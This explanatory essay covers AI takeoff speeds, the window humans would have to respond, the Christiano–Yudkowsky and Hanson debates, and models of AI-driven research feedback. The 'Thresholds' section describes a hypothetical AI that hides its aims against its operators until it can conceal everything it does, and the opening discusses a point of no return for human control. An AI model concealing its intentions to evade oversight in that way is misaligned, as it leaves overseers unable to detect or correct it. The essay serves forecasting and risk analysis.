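# Slow and fast AI takeoff, and how long humans would have to respond

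## What takeoff speed and the response window are

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do most AI research to AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all tasks. Takeoff speed is how long that transition takes in calendar time. A fast takeoff lasts from weeks to about a year, and a slow one lasts several years or decades. People argue about takeoff speed because it affects how long people would have to correct mistakes, make rules or stop development once AI systems begin to do the work of AI researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

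The worry about fast takeoff comes from the software feedback loop, in which better AI does more AI research and so produces better AI, without needing new hardware. If the loop accelerates and produces years of progress in months, the takeoff is called an intelligence explosion. The loop may also stall, or run slowly enough for parliaments to keep up.

The response window is the time people have to act. It opens with the first clear signs of takeoff and closes at the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. How much people can achieve in that time depends on human leverage, their practical power to change, slow or stop what AI systems and their developers do. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return could come years before any AI visibly holds power. In one of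 his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to a sealed environment, but it is already too late because nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and too little time is left to talk them out of it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* rejects the idea of a critical point beyond which humans cannot stay in control. It argues that capability is different from power, because a system's effect on the world depends heavily on the setting in which people place it. This seems a good objection to a precise date, but a weaker one to the concept, because Kokotajlo already allowed that influence might decline over several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, allows this too and still finds the term useful.

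### Four ways to measure a takeoff

Any length needs a start and an end, and people pick different ones.

The classic definition measures takeoff from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, credits this definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and complains that both terms are vague. AGI usually means AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work a human can do, but people who expect it within a year or two often mean something less capable. Their definition makes takeoff start earlier and leaves the end unchanged, so takeoff counts as longer even if AI progress is the same. Superintelligence is also hard to pin down. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as AI whose lead over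 the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed scale for measuring such leads.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* mainly measures takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. The report weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if an organisation that made the change a priority could profitably put the AI to work within a year, and if there were enough chips to replace every human who does the task. Actually replacing those people is a further step, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out, because companies still have to adapt the AI to particular jobs.

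Lifland and co-authors at the AI Futures Project use two milestones closer to the loop itself. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would choose to use alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time from SAR to TED-AI covers only a period when AI could do all the research. A company might recognise a SAR from its own staffing choices, but TED-AI is harder to identify, and the AI Futures Project warns that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

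*Takeoff speeds*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Christiano's test classifies a takeoff as slow or fast but doesn't measure how long it lasts. To put a number on takeoff speed, Davidson divides each doubling time by the next, and calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. The doublings from 1100 to 1913, which include the industrial revolution, had ratios between 2 and 3, so a fast takeoff on this scale would speed up growth more sharply than industrialisation did. Davidson also tracks the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5% to 20%, the point at which humans would probably struggle to keep up.

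A hypothetical timeline shows how far these measures diverge. At month 0, AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. At month 20 it can do most AI research, and at month 24 it is a SAR. At month 30 it could automate every cognitive task, which also makes it AGI. TED-AI follows at month 36 and superintelligence at month 48. World output grows 3% a year for the first three years, then 4%, 10% and 30% in the next three, and more than doubles in the seventh.

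| Measure | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI research to far beyond the best humans | month 20 | month 48 | 28 months |
| AGI to superintelligence | month 30 | month 48 | 18 months |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | month 0 | month 30 | 30 months |
| SAR to TED-AI | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | – | – | fast: output rises only 53% in the four years before it doubles in one |
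| 5% to 20% annual growth | year 5 | year 6 | about 1 year |

The same events can last twelve months or thirty, depending on how takeoff is measured. The response window is measured separately. Suppose the first clear signs reach the public at month 22, and the point of no return falls at month 34 because by then nobody could run the leading laboratories, or their security, without the AI. The window is twelve months, less than half of the 28-month takeoff. The economy grows at an ordinary 3% throughout, so anyone who waited for the growth figures to change would miss the window. Monitoring that caught the signs four months sooner would lengthen the window by a third without changing the takeoff.

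Writers also use different labels for the same timeline. In Bostrom's scheme, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Christiano expected the change to take years and called that slow, but it would be moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

### Three pairs that people confuse

Timelines are about when a milestone arrives, while takeoff is about how long the transition lasts. Someone could expect a SAR in 2027 followed by ten years of gradual change, or a SAR in 2045 and superintelligence a few months later. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI now hold a version of the first view, in which AGI arrives very soon but the world is transformed much later.

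Takeoff speed does affect when human-level AI arrives, and a more gradual takeoff can bring it sooner. If AI speeds up research a little before it matches humans, and then a little more, progress accelerates earlier. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes this point while holding the difficulty of the research constant. Davidson likewise notes that, for a given training requirement, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for AGI, because earlier systems did less to help.

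A takeoff can be continuous without being slow. A discontinuity is a jump in progress, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. A capability that doubles every month grows smoothly, but after a year it is 4,096 times higher. Progress can also jump once and then plateau for decades. Much of the argument between Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is about whether there will be jumps before AI reaches human level, not about whether progress would be very quick afterwards. One clear benefit of continuity for the response window is that weaker versions of a dangerous capability appear first, though not necessarily long before the dangerous version.

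AI's capabilities and its effects in the world can grow at different speeds, and either can grow faster than the other. Davidson gives one case in which regulation and safety concerns keep very capable AI out of the economy and then ease over decades, and another in which rules hold AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned AGI suddenly disempowers humanity. Physical limits can also restrict AI's economic effect. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour with fixed machinery and technology raises output only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Adoption can also be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and gives even odds that it lasts less than ten years.

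Suppose the AI dates in the invented timeline stay the same, but slow construction and cautious regulators hold growth to 12%, 18%, 25% and 35% in four successive years before any one-year doubling. Output more than doubles over those four years, so Christiano's test now returns "slow" for exactly the same machines. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that the test can also err the other way, returning "fast" when AI is growing steadily. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the economy and quadruples every year while the rest stands still. Total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355, so the economy moves from near-stagnation to more than doubling in a year even though AI's growth rate never changes.

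Cotra's solution is to measure progress in physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year once AI does all their intellectual work. On the fast view, software becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries of invention arrive within months or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop has to include automated factories and chip plants, so visible changes come earlier, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. This measure captures what most people care about, but it gives poor warning, because on the fast view it barely changes until software is already far ahead.

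### What AI progress is made of

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform, counted in individual operations. Developers use it to train models, run the finished models, and try out new ideas. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. The stock of chips therefore limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies can work at once. Davidson priced compute using the Nvidia A100, a chip that rented for about $1 an hour and performed roughly 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A standard but contestable estimate for the human brain is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so matching the brain's arithmetic cost about $10 an hour.

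Algorithms are the network's design, the training procedure, and the methods developers use to select and prepare data. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute. A company can apply it to all its chips as soon as it works, without building a factory, so the software feedback loop could in principle run quickly. However, finding out whether an algorithm works usually takes experiments, which use compute.

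Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as many operations and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. The resulting model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods and thirty times as many operations. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for the larger share of progress toward AGI.

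A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's error to its size and to the data and compute used to train it. A simple version for compute alone is L = E + A·C<sup>−α</sup>, where L is the error, C is the compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The exponent α determines how quickly error falls as compute grows. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the reducible error, and halving that error would take about a million times the compute. Error here measures how poorly a model predicts data, and it is only a loose guide to what the model can do. A small drop in error may bring a large gain in usefulness or hardly any.

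### From Good to Bostrom

Algorithms come from researchers, so an AI that does research helps produce the algorithms that AI depends on. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of this idea in a 1965 paper. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

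Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to lectures of 1949 in which the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity. Above that level, automata can build others more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive, while simpler automata can only build ones simpler still. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". Good (1962) sketched a route that began with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then one with that of a baby Newton. This last machine would then be educated, taught its own construction and asked for a larger and more economical design. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took von Neumann's word "singularity", which had referred to accelerating progress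 in general, and linked it to superhuman intelligence.

Bostrom's book turned the explosion into a question of rates. Its basic equation, as *Superintelligence 6* gives it, is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point, which Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. Suppose that from then on optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially and each doubling takes as long as the last. If recalcitrance falls, the doublings come faster and faster. If it rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel and progress is a straight line.

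Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall and judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, without excluding a slow one. The summary questioned his argument. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot settle the question alone. The argument looked weakest in its claim that heavy investment in a roughly human-level AI would either set off explosive growth by itself or bring the project close to crossover, the point where the AI supplies most of its own improvement.

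## The arguments for a gradual and for a sudden takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, the 2018 essay that is the source of the four-year doubling test, Christiano asked what the world would already look like by the time a project built Bostrom's roughly human-level AI. He argued that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, because a weaker version is easier to make. He expected the weaker version to have almost as large an effect on growth and military strength, so he concluded that weaker systems will have transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrives.

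Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual because investors would fund weaker but profitable AI first. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Growth therefore wouldn't jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. He thought the history of technology supported this view, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

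A slow takeoff means AI has larger effects earlier. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040. If takeoff is sudden, the world in 2037 is much like the world in 2018, but with better software. If takeoff is gradual, by 2037 AI has already doubled the world economy within a four-year period, and governments are making AI policy during an upheaval.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay at length on Discord, and Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the date when superintelligence arrives isn't fixed. He argued that people who expected a gradual takeoff usually expected superintelligence later, so, counting from 2021, they also expected AI to change the world later. He also rejected the growth figures. In his view, the economy grows at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, and growth never reaches 3,000%.

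Each of them is right about the comparison he has in mind. If the arrival date of superintelligence is fixed, a gradual takeoff brings bigger effects earlier. Counting from today, whether it does depends on when each person expects superintelligence. The wording is confusing enough that *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

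### Thresholds

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI comes first, but denied that slightly worse technology has only slightly smaller effects. One of his examples was a nuclear reactor, in which each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each one causes. At a factor of 0.999, the chain reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. An hour before the first reactor went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical and produced next to no power. AI that improves itself might behave similarly, with each improvement leading on average to slightly less than one further improvement, and then one day to slightly more.

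But the Chicago reactor also shows that growth past a threshold can be manageable. Each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the last, and power took roughly two minutes to double because some neutrons are released after a delay. The operators had time to watch the instruments and push the control rods back in. So a sharp threshold doesn't by itself make takeoff fast. The speed also depends on how long each generation takes, which for AI is the time needed to find an improvement, test it and train it into a new model.

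An AI's effects can also jump when its ability grows smoothly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to act against its operators. While it can hide only 95% of what it does, it doesn't act against them, because it expects them to notice. Once it can hide everything, it acts. People who judged it by its behaviour would get no warning during the years its ability was growing.

He thought regulation would mask progress in the economy as well. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour rather than a day changes little if approval takes most of the time. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed this a week later, Christiano answered that early growth would come from factories, robots, solar panels and chips, where regulation causes less delay, and that housing and medicine hardly mattered to anyone's account of takeoff. Cotra added that companies were already using AI in their back-end operations,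 for example at Google, where it helped distribute work among chips.

In that conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to identifying their real disagreement. Christiano proposed asking how long a given AI would take to reach superintelligence by improving itself with no human help. He guessed that this time falls smoothly as AI advances, perhaps halving each year. At that rate it would fall from two years to two hours in 13 years, so an AI that needed two years would finish long before anyone built one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI comes first, but not that it comes more than two years earlier. As Cotra put it, the time is infinite for weak systems, which would never reach superintelligence on their own, and the two men disagreed about how long it would be when it first became finite. Christiano expected it to start very long and then shrink, while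 Yudkowsky expected it to be short from the beginning.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden takeoff. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lines separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans build reactors. If AI goes through a stage like the chimpanzee's, it might be nearly useless until shortly before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

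His answer was that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving more offspring, not for being useful. Scientific ability did little to help them reproduce, so usefulness could stay near zero and then rise suddenly as a side effect. AI developers want usefulness at every step, so they would adopt general reasoning as soon as it helped. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest number of genes turned an ape's brain into one that could get from chipping flint to nuclear engineering. He concluded that in some designs a small change brings many abilities at once, and that AI developers may find one.

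Cotra pressed Yudkowsky on how much the brain's design changed between chimpanzees and humans. If humans differ mainly in brain size, then their extra ability came from enlarging the same design, which is roughly how developers improve AI when they scale it up. Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence would then be less dangerous than he believed. He thought size was unlikely to be the main difference, because elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than apes could. He concluded that better algorithms must have come first. Christiano replied that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. He thought the important improvements were probably already present in chimpanzees, and that the last step was mostly size. Cotra asked for a calculation of how soon human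 intelligence should have evolved if size were the main difference, and Yudkowsky didn't have one.

I think evolution shows that a small change in design can bring a very large gain. But it is a single case, and it took millions of years, so it is little help in estimating how many months a developer would take to get from one design to the next. Experience has also weakened the idea that AI would pass through a useless chimpanzee stage, because language models already brought in money in 2023, when they could do few jobs from start to finish. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's answer, moved its author only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. It also points out that the gradual takeoff Christiano expects is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

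### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump in progress is more likely for AI than for technologies in general, for which it calls the base rate extremely low. It still considers the question open.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed at length a jump in the performance of programs that play the board game Go. These programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their wins and losses. The Google lab DeepMind put its strongest program about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five. Christiano first guessed that DeepMind was five years ahead of schedule, then revised this to about ten after working through the numbers.

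Christiano attributed the jump in Go to neglect. Hardly anyone had spent much on Go AI before a large company did, so easy gains remained. He expected jumps to become rarer as investment grew, and he expected the industry to have invested trillions by the time AI could transform the world. Yudkowsky replied that money goes where people expect the breakthrough, which is often the wrong place. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny share of the world's spending on transport, and a dangerous AI could likewise be an unusual prototype on the margins of a well-funded field. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for things that people could know but few do, and complained that Christiano's picture of the world didn't include any.

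The historical cases support Yudkowsky's argument less than he suggests. The Wright Flyer flew when earlier machines had not, but aeroplanes needed years of improvement before they mattered much, and by then they were an industry. The atomic bomb is a better example of a sudden effect, but it took years and tens of billions of dollars to build, and Christiano estimated that the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. AI as Normal Technology, which distinguishes an AI's capability from its effects, calls nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI.

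Yudkowsky also distrusted forecasts that extend a curve. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky granted that computing power had followed the curve, but argued that human-level AI hadn't appeared in 2010 because the curve left out algorithms. Christiano thought Moravec had expected human-level AI when the $1,000 machine arrived, around 2030, and considered him one of the better forecasters of his day. As of late 2026, the 2030 date looks even more plausible. Their disagreement over which date Moravec meant also supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people can nearly always find a trend that fits afterwards. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives a larger example. Ten thousand years of world output fit one accelerating curve, but the industrial revolution looks sudden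 on a scale of millennia.

### Hanson's many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008. Hanson thinks that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that most innovation consists of small improvements by many firms. A firm that gets ahead still trades with others, and rivals copy its ideas, so much of its gain spreads to the wider economy. On this view, no single project can overtake the rest of the world by improving itself, and there may never be a particular day when someone invents AGI.

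This claim is mainly about who takes part in a takeoff, which could still be very fast. Hanson wrote in 2008 that growth had sped up enormously twice, with farming and then with industry. A third change on the same scale would reduce the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Even if thousands of firms shared in that growth, governments would have almost no time to respond.

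Hanson's record is mixed. Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as evidence against him, and Yudkowsky was right about generality. One model can now write software, translate and do mathematics, which people would not have expected from Hanson's picture of separate tools. Hanson has done better on the number of leading developers. Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. But a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI began to do years of research in that time.

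### What each side predicted

Christiano kept offering bets, and Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying he didn't know much about the years before the end. They did agree to bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log<sub>2</sub>(16/8) = 1 bit of credibility, which doubles his weight relative to Christiano's. If none did, Christiano would gain log<sub>2</sub>(92/84), about an eighth of a bit.

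Yudkowsky was closer. Commenters disagreed about whether the July 2025 results met the exact terms, but the ability clearly existed by the deadline. It had a precursor, since an AI had reached silver standard a year earlier. Christiano had said that silver wouldn't surprise him, but progress was faster than he expected.

The economic record favours Christiano. He predicted that AI would gradually become useful in many industries while investment rose very fast. Yudkowsky said that trillions of dollars in AI sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and that spending above $50 billion on a single AGI project would look at least a little like Christiano's world. By 2026, more than a billion people used AI and the leading developers earned tens of billions of dollars a year. Several technology companies were each spending over $50 billion a year on data centres and equipment, though much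 of that served existing customers. All this happened before there was a superhuman AI researcher. Yudkowsky can fairly say that he never ruled it out, since he had allowed for a much better coding assistant and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions within ten years.

Christiano's details were less accurate. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, would start with revenue below $10 million a year and double it annually, which would put it below $160 million in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code, which came out in May 2025, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year about six months later. He also expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before AI could carry out the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. AI agents in 2026 can do much of that work, but the economy is growing about 3% a year, and doubling in four years requires 19%.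 Christiano allowed that such abilities might appear at the start of the doubling, so the prediction could still come true, but growth would have to rise sharply very soon.

Christiano later estimated how strongly the revenue supports the gradual view. He assumed that, under the sudden view, AI's yearly impact before takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Once impact passes $100 billion without a takeoff, four of the six steps are ruled out. Proponents of the gradual view expected this, so the odds in its favor triple, and someone who started at even odds should now be 75% confident in it.

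Defenders of a sudden takeoff reply that their theory is about a kind of AI nobody has built yet. It doesn't predict how much language models will earn, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. I find this only partly convincing. If existing kinds of AI transform the economy by themselves, the takeoff will have been gradual, so the sudden view requires some limit on what they can do. Until its defenders specify that limit, their view is compatible with almost any result before the takeoff, so those results can give it little support.

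Even so, a gradual start is weak evidence of how fast the final stage will go. The revenue came from AI working alongside people, when humans still did or directed most AI research. Christiano himself described a version in which AI progress doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then doubles in six months, then in three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after AI takes over the research would fit into a single year. He thought this rather unlikely, but it is consistent with everything he predicted about the years before the speedup.

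Davidson's model describes a gradual takeoff, but AI still goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them in only about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten. His best guess is that superintelligence follows one to twelve months later. The software feedback loop makes both stages short, without requiring a secret insight or a sudden jump in capability. How short they are depends on how much further progress each improvement brings.

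## How AI that improves AI could speed itself up

The software feedback loop determines how much further progress each improvement brings. A developer trains a model that can do AI research and runs many copies of it. The copies find better algorithms and training data, which the developer uses to train a better model or run more copies on the same chips. The next round then starts with more and better AI researchers. To isolate the effect of software, suppose the number of chips never grows. AI could also speed up chip design and factory building, but those loops take years.

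The AI workforce could be very large, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated its size from tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. OpenAI alone can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 while working on an eight-hour research task. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed at the leading companies, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

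This assumes that an expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's models. The research group Forethought warned in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better software reduced the computing power they need.

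A bigger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Forethought illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in six weeks. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

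### When the loop accelerates

Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research labour the developer can get from its fixed stock of chips. A doubling of A is any improvement worth as much as having twice as many copies. Let R be all the research that anyone has done so far. The standard model has two parts:

A = R<sup>r</sup>

rate at which R grows = k·A

where k is a constant. The exponent r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. For A to double, R must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new research as the last. Meanwhile the workforce has become twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before.

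At r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but there is also twice as much labour to do it, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Doublings get shorter when r is above 1, so progress accelerates, and longer when r is below 1. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power doubles each time A does, and r depends on how quickly recalcitrance catches up. In the example with papers, r is about 0.63 when the requirement triples with each doubling and about 1.7 when it rises by half.

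Suppose the first doubling takes two months, and consider how long ten doublings take, which make software about 1,000 times better.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First two doublings | All ten doublings | Tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.4 months | 6.6 months | 3 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 12.6 months | 3 weeks |
| 1 | the same | 4 months | 20 months | 2 months |
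| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.7 months | about 9 years | 2.4 years |

Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.7 lengthens the process from one year to nine. A law that takes three years to write and bring into force would come too late in the first three rows of the table. With r = 0.7, the law would take effect before the last three doublings, but software would already be about 100 times better than at the start.

It is also hard to estimate r from the early months. After two doublings, the case with r = 2 is only 11 days ahead of the case with r = 1.2, and less than six weeks ahead of the case with r = 0.7. The other eight doublings then take about three months if r = 2, nine months if r = 1.2, and eight and a half years if r = 0.7. Anyone estimating r by watching the loop run would have to measure software progress to within a few weeks, and if r turned out to be 2, half the available time would be gone by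 then.

AI software can still improve quickly when r is below 1. If AI has already cut the first doubling to one month, Forethought calculates that with r = 0.7 the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year. Forethought roughly compares this to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in early 2025, which came partly from better hardware and bigger budgets. The 30-fold improvement, however, would start from AI that can already do all AI research.

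### How long one round takes

With r = 2, the doublings shrink so quickly that any number of them take less than seven months in total. Under the equation, software therefore becomes infinitely good by a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and traces the problem to an assumption that each bit of research immediately makes the researchers better. In practice, an improvement helps only after someone has tested it and built it into a working system. Ord calls the time for one full loop the "generation time".

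As in the Chicago reactor, the delay between generations limits how fast growth can be. If that delay can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the level of software, A, never becomes infinite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, for example if each round roughly squares A and so roughly doubles its number of digits.

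Ord thinks generation time probably has a minimum. In the explosion he describes, progress starts at its human-only rate. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth stays exponential at a fast, steady rate, then levels off as software approaches its limits. Even if the equation above fits well for only a short time, capability could increase by a very large amount during that time.

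Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If that stayed true, people would have about four chances a year to examine a model before it built the next, but they would have to judge larger jumps each time. Other self-improvement loops are much quicker. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord expects gains from these quick loops to run out unless the underlying model changes too. Forethought points out that developers can also shorten training itself. If efficiency improves 30-fold, they can cut the run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. It is therefore unclear how short each round of improvement can get. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

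### Estimating r

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of AI research, so researchers estimate r from past human research by comparing how fast software improved in a field with how fast research effort grew. Forethought gives most weight to an analysis of image recognition by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. From 2012 to 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

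In other fields, the central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reducing the data that game-playing AIs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, the median improvement was 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. Forethought's best guess was between 1 and 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware because researchers in all these cases had more compute every year.

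In a second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from the image-recognition figure and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
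| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. Omitting the first correction gives an r of about 0.6, while omitting the one for hardware scale gives about 2.1. In the worked example, ten doublings take 28 years at 0.6 and six months at 2.1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the corrections are partly guesswork and use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a probability of about 60% that r is above 1. Their separate estimate, which counts only savings in the cost of running AI, is between 1 and 2. It avoids the difficult question of what a more capable model is worth, but leaves out the deductions for fixed hardware.

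Davidson and Houlden's model is less sensitive to r than the simple equation, because doubling the labour doesn't double the research done. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. The model represents this with a second number, p, and each doubling takes 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the last. The simple equation has p = 1, while Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3. With p = 0.3, the ten doublings in the table take 13 months at r = 2, 17 months at r = 1.2 and 31 months at r = 0.7. The slowest case takes a little over 2 times as long as the fastest, compared with 16 times under the simple equation. With this smaller gap, the loop's starting speed matters about as much as whether it accelerates.

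### From r to years of progress

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early attempt to simulate the whole period leading up to AGI. It started with an estimate of the training compute AGI would need using 2020 algorithms, with a median of 10<sup>36</sup> operations. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times less effective compute than AI able to do all of them. In the model, the length of takeoff is the time developers take to close that gap by spending more, buying better chips and finding better algorithms, with AI doing a growing share of the research. Closing it would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold. In his simulations, help from AI made developers close the gap about two and a half times as fast.

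Assuming no sudden jumps in progress, Davidson estimated a probability of about 15% that takeoff would take less than one year and about 60% that it would take less than five. Allowing for jumps raised the one-year estimate to about 25%. The results depended heavily on how hard AGI was to build. With a median requirement of 10<sup>31</sup> operations, his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year rose to about 40%. These figures are now historical, and he revised his views again in November 2026.

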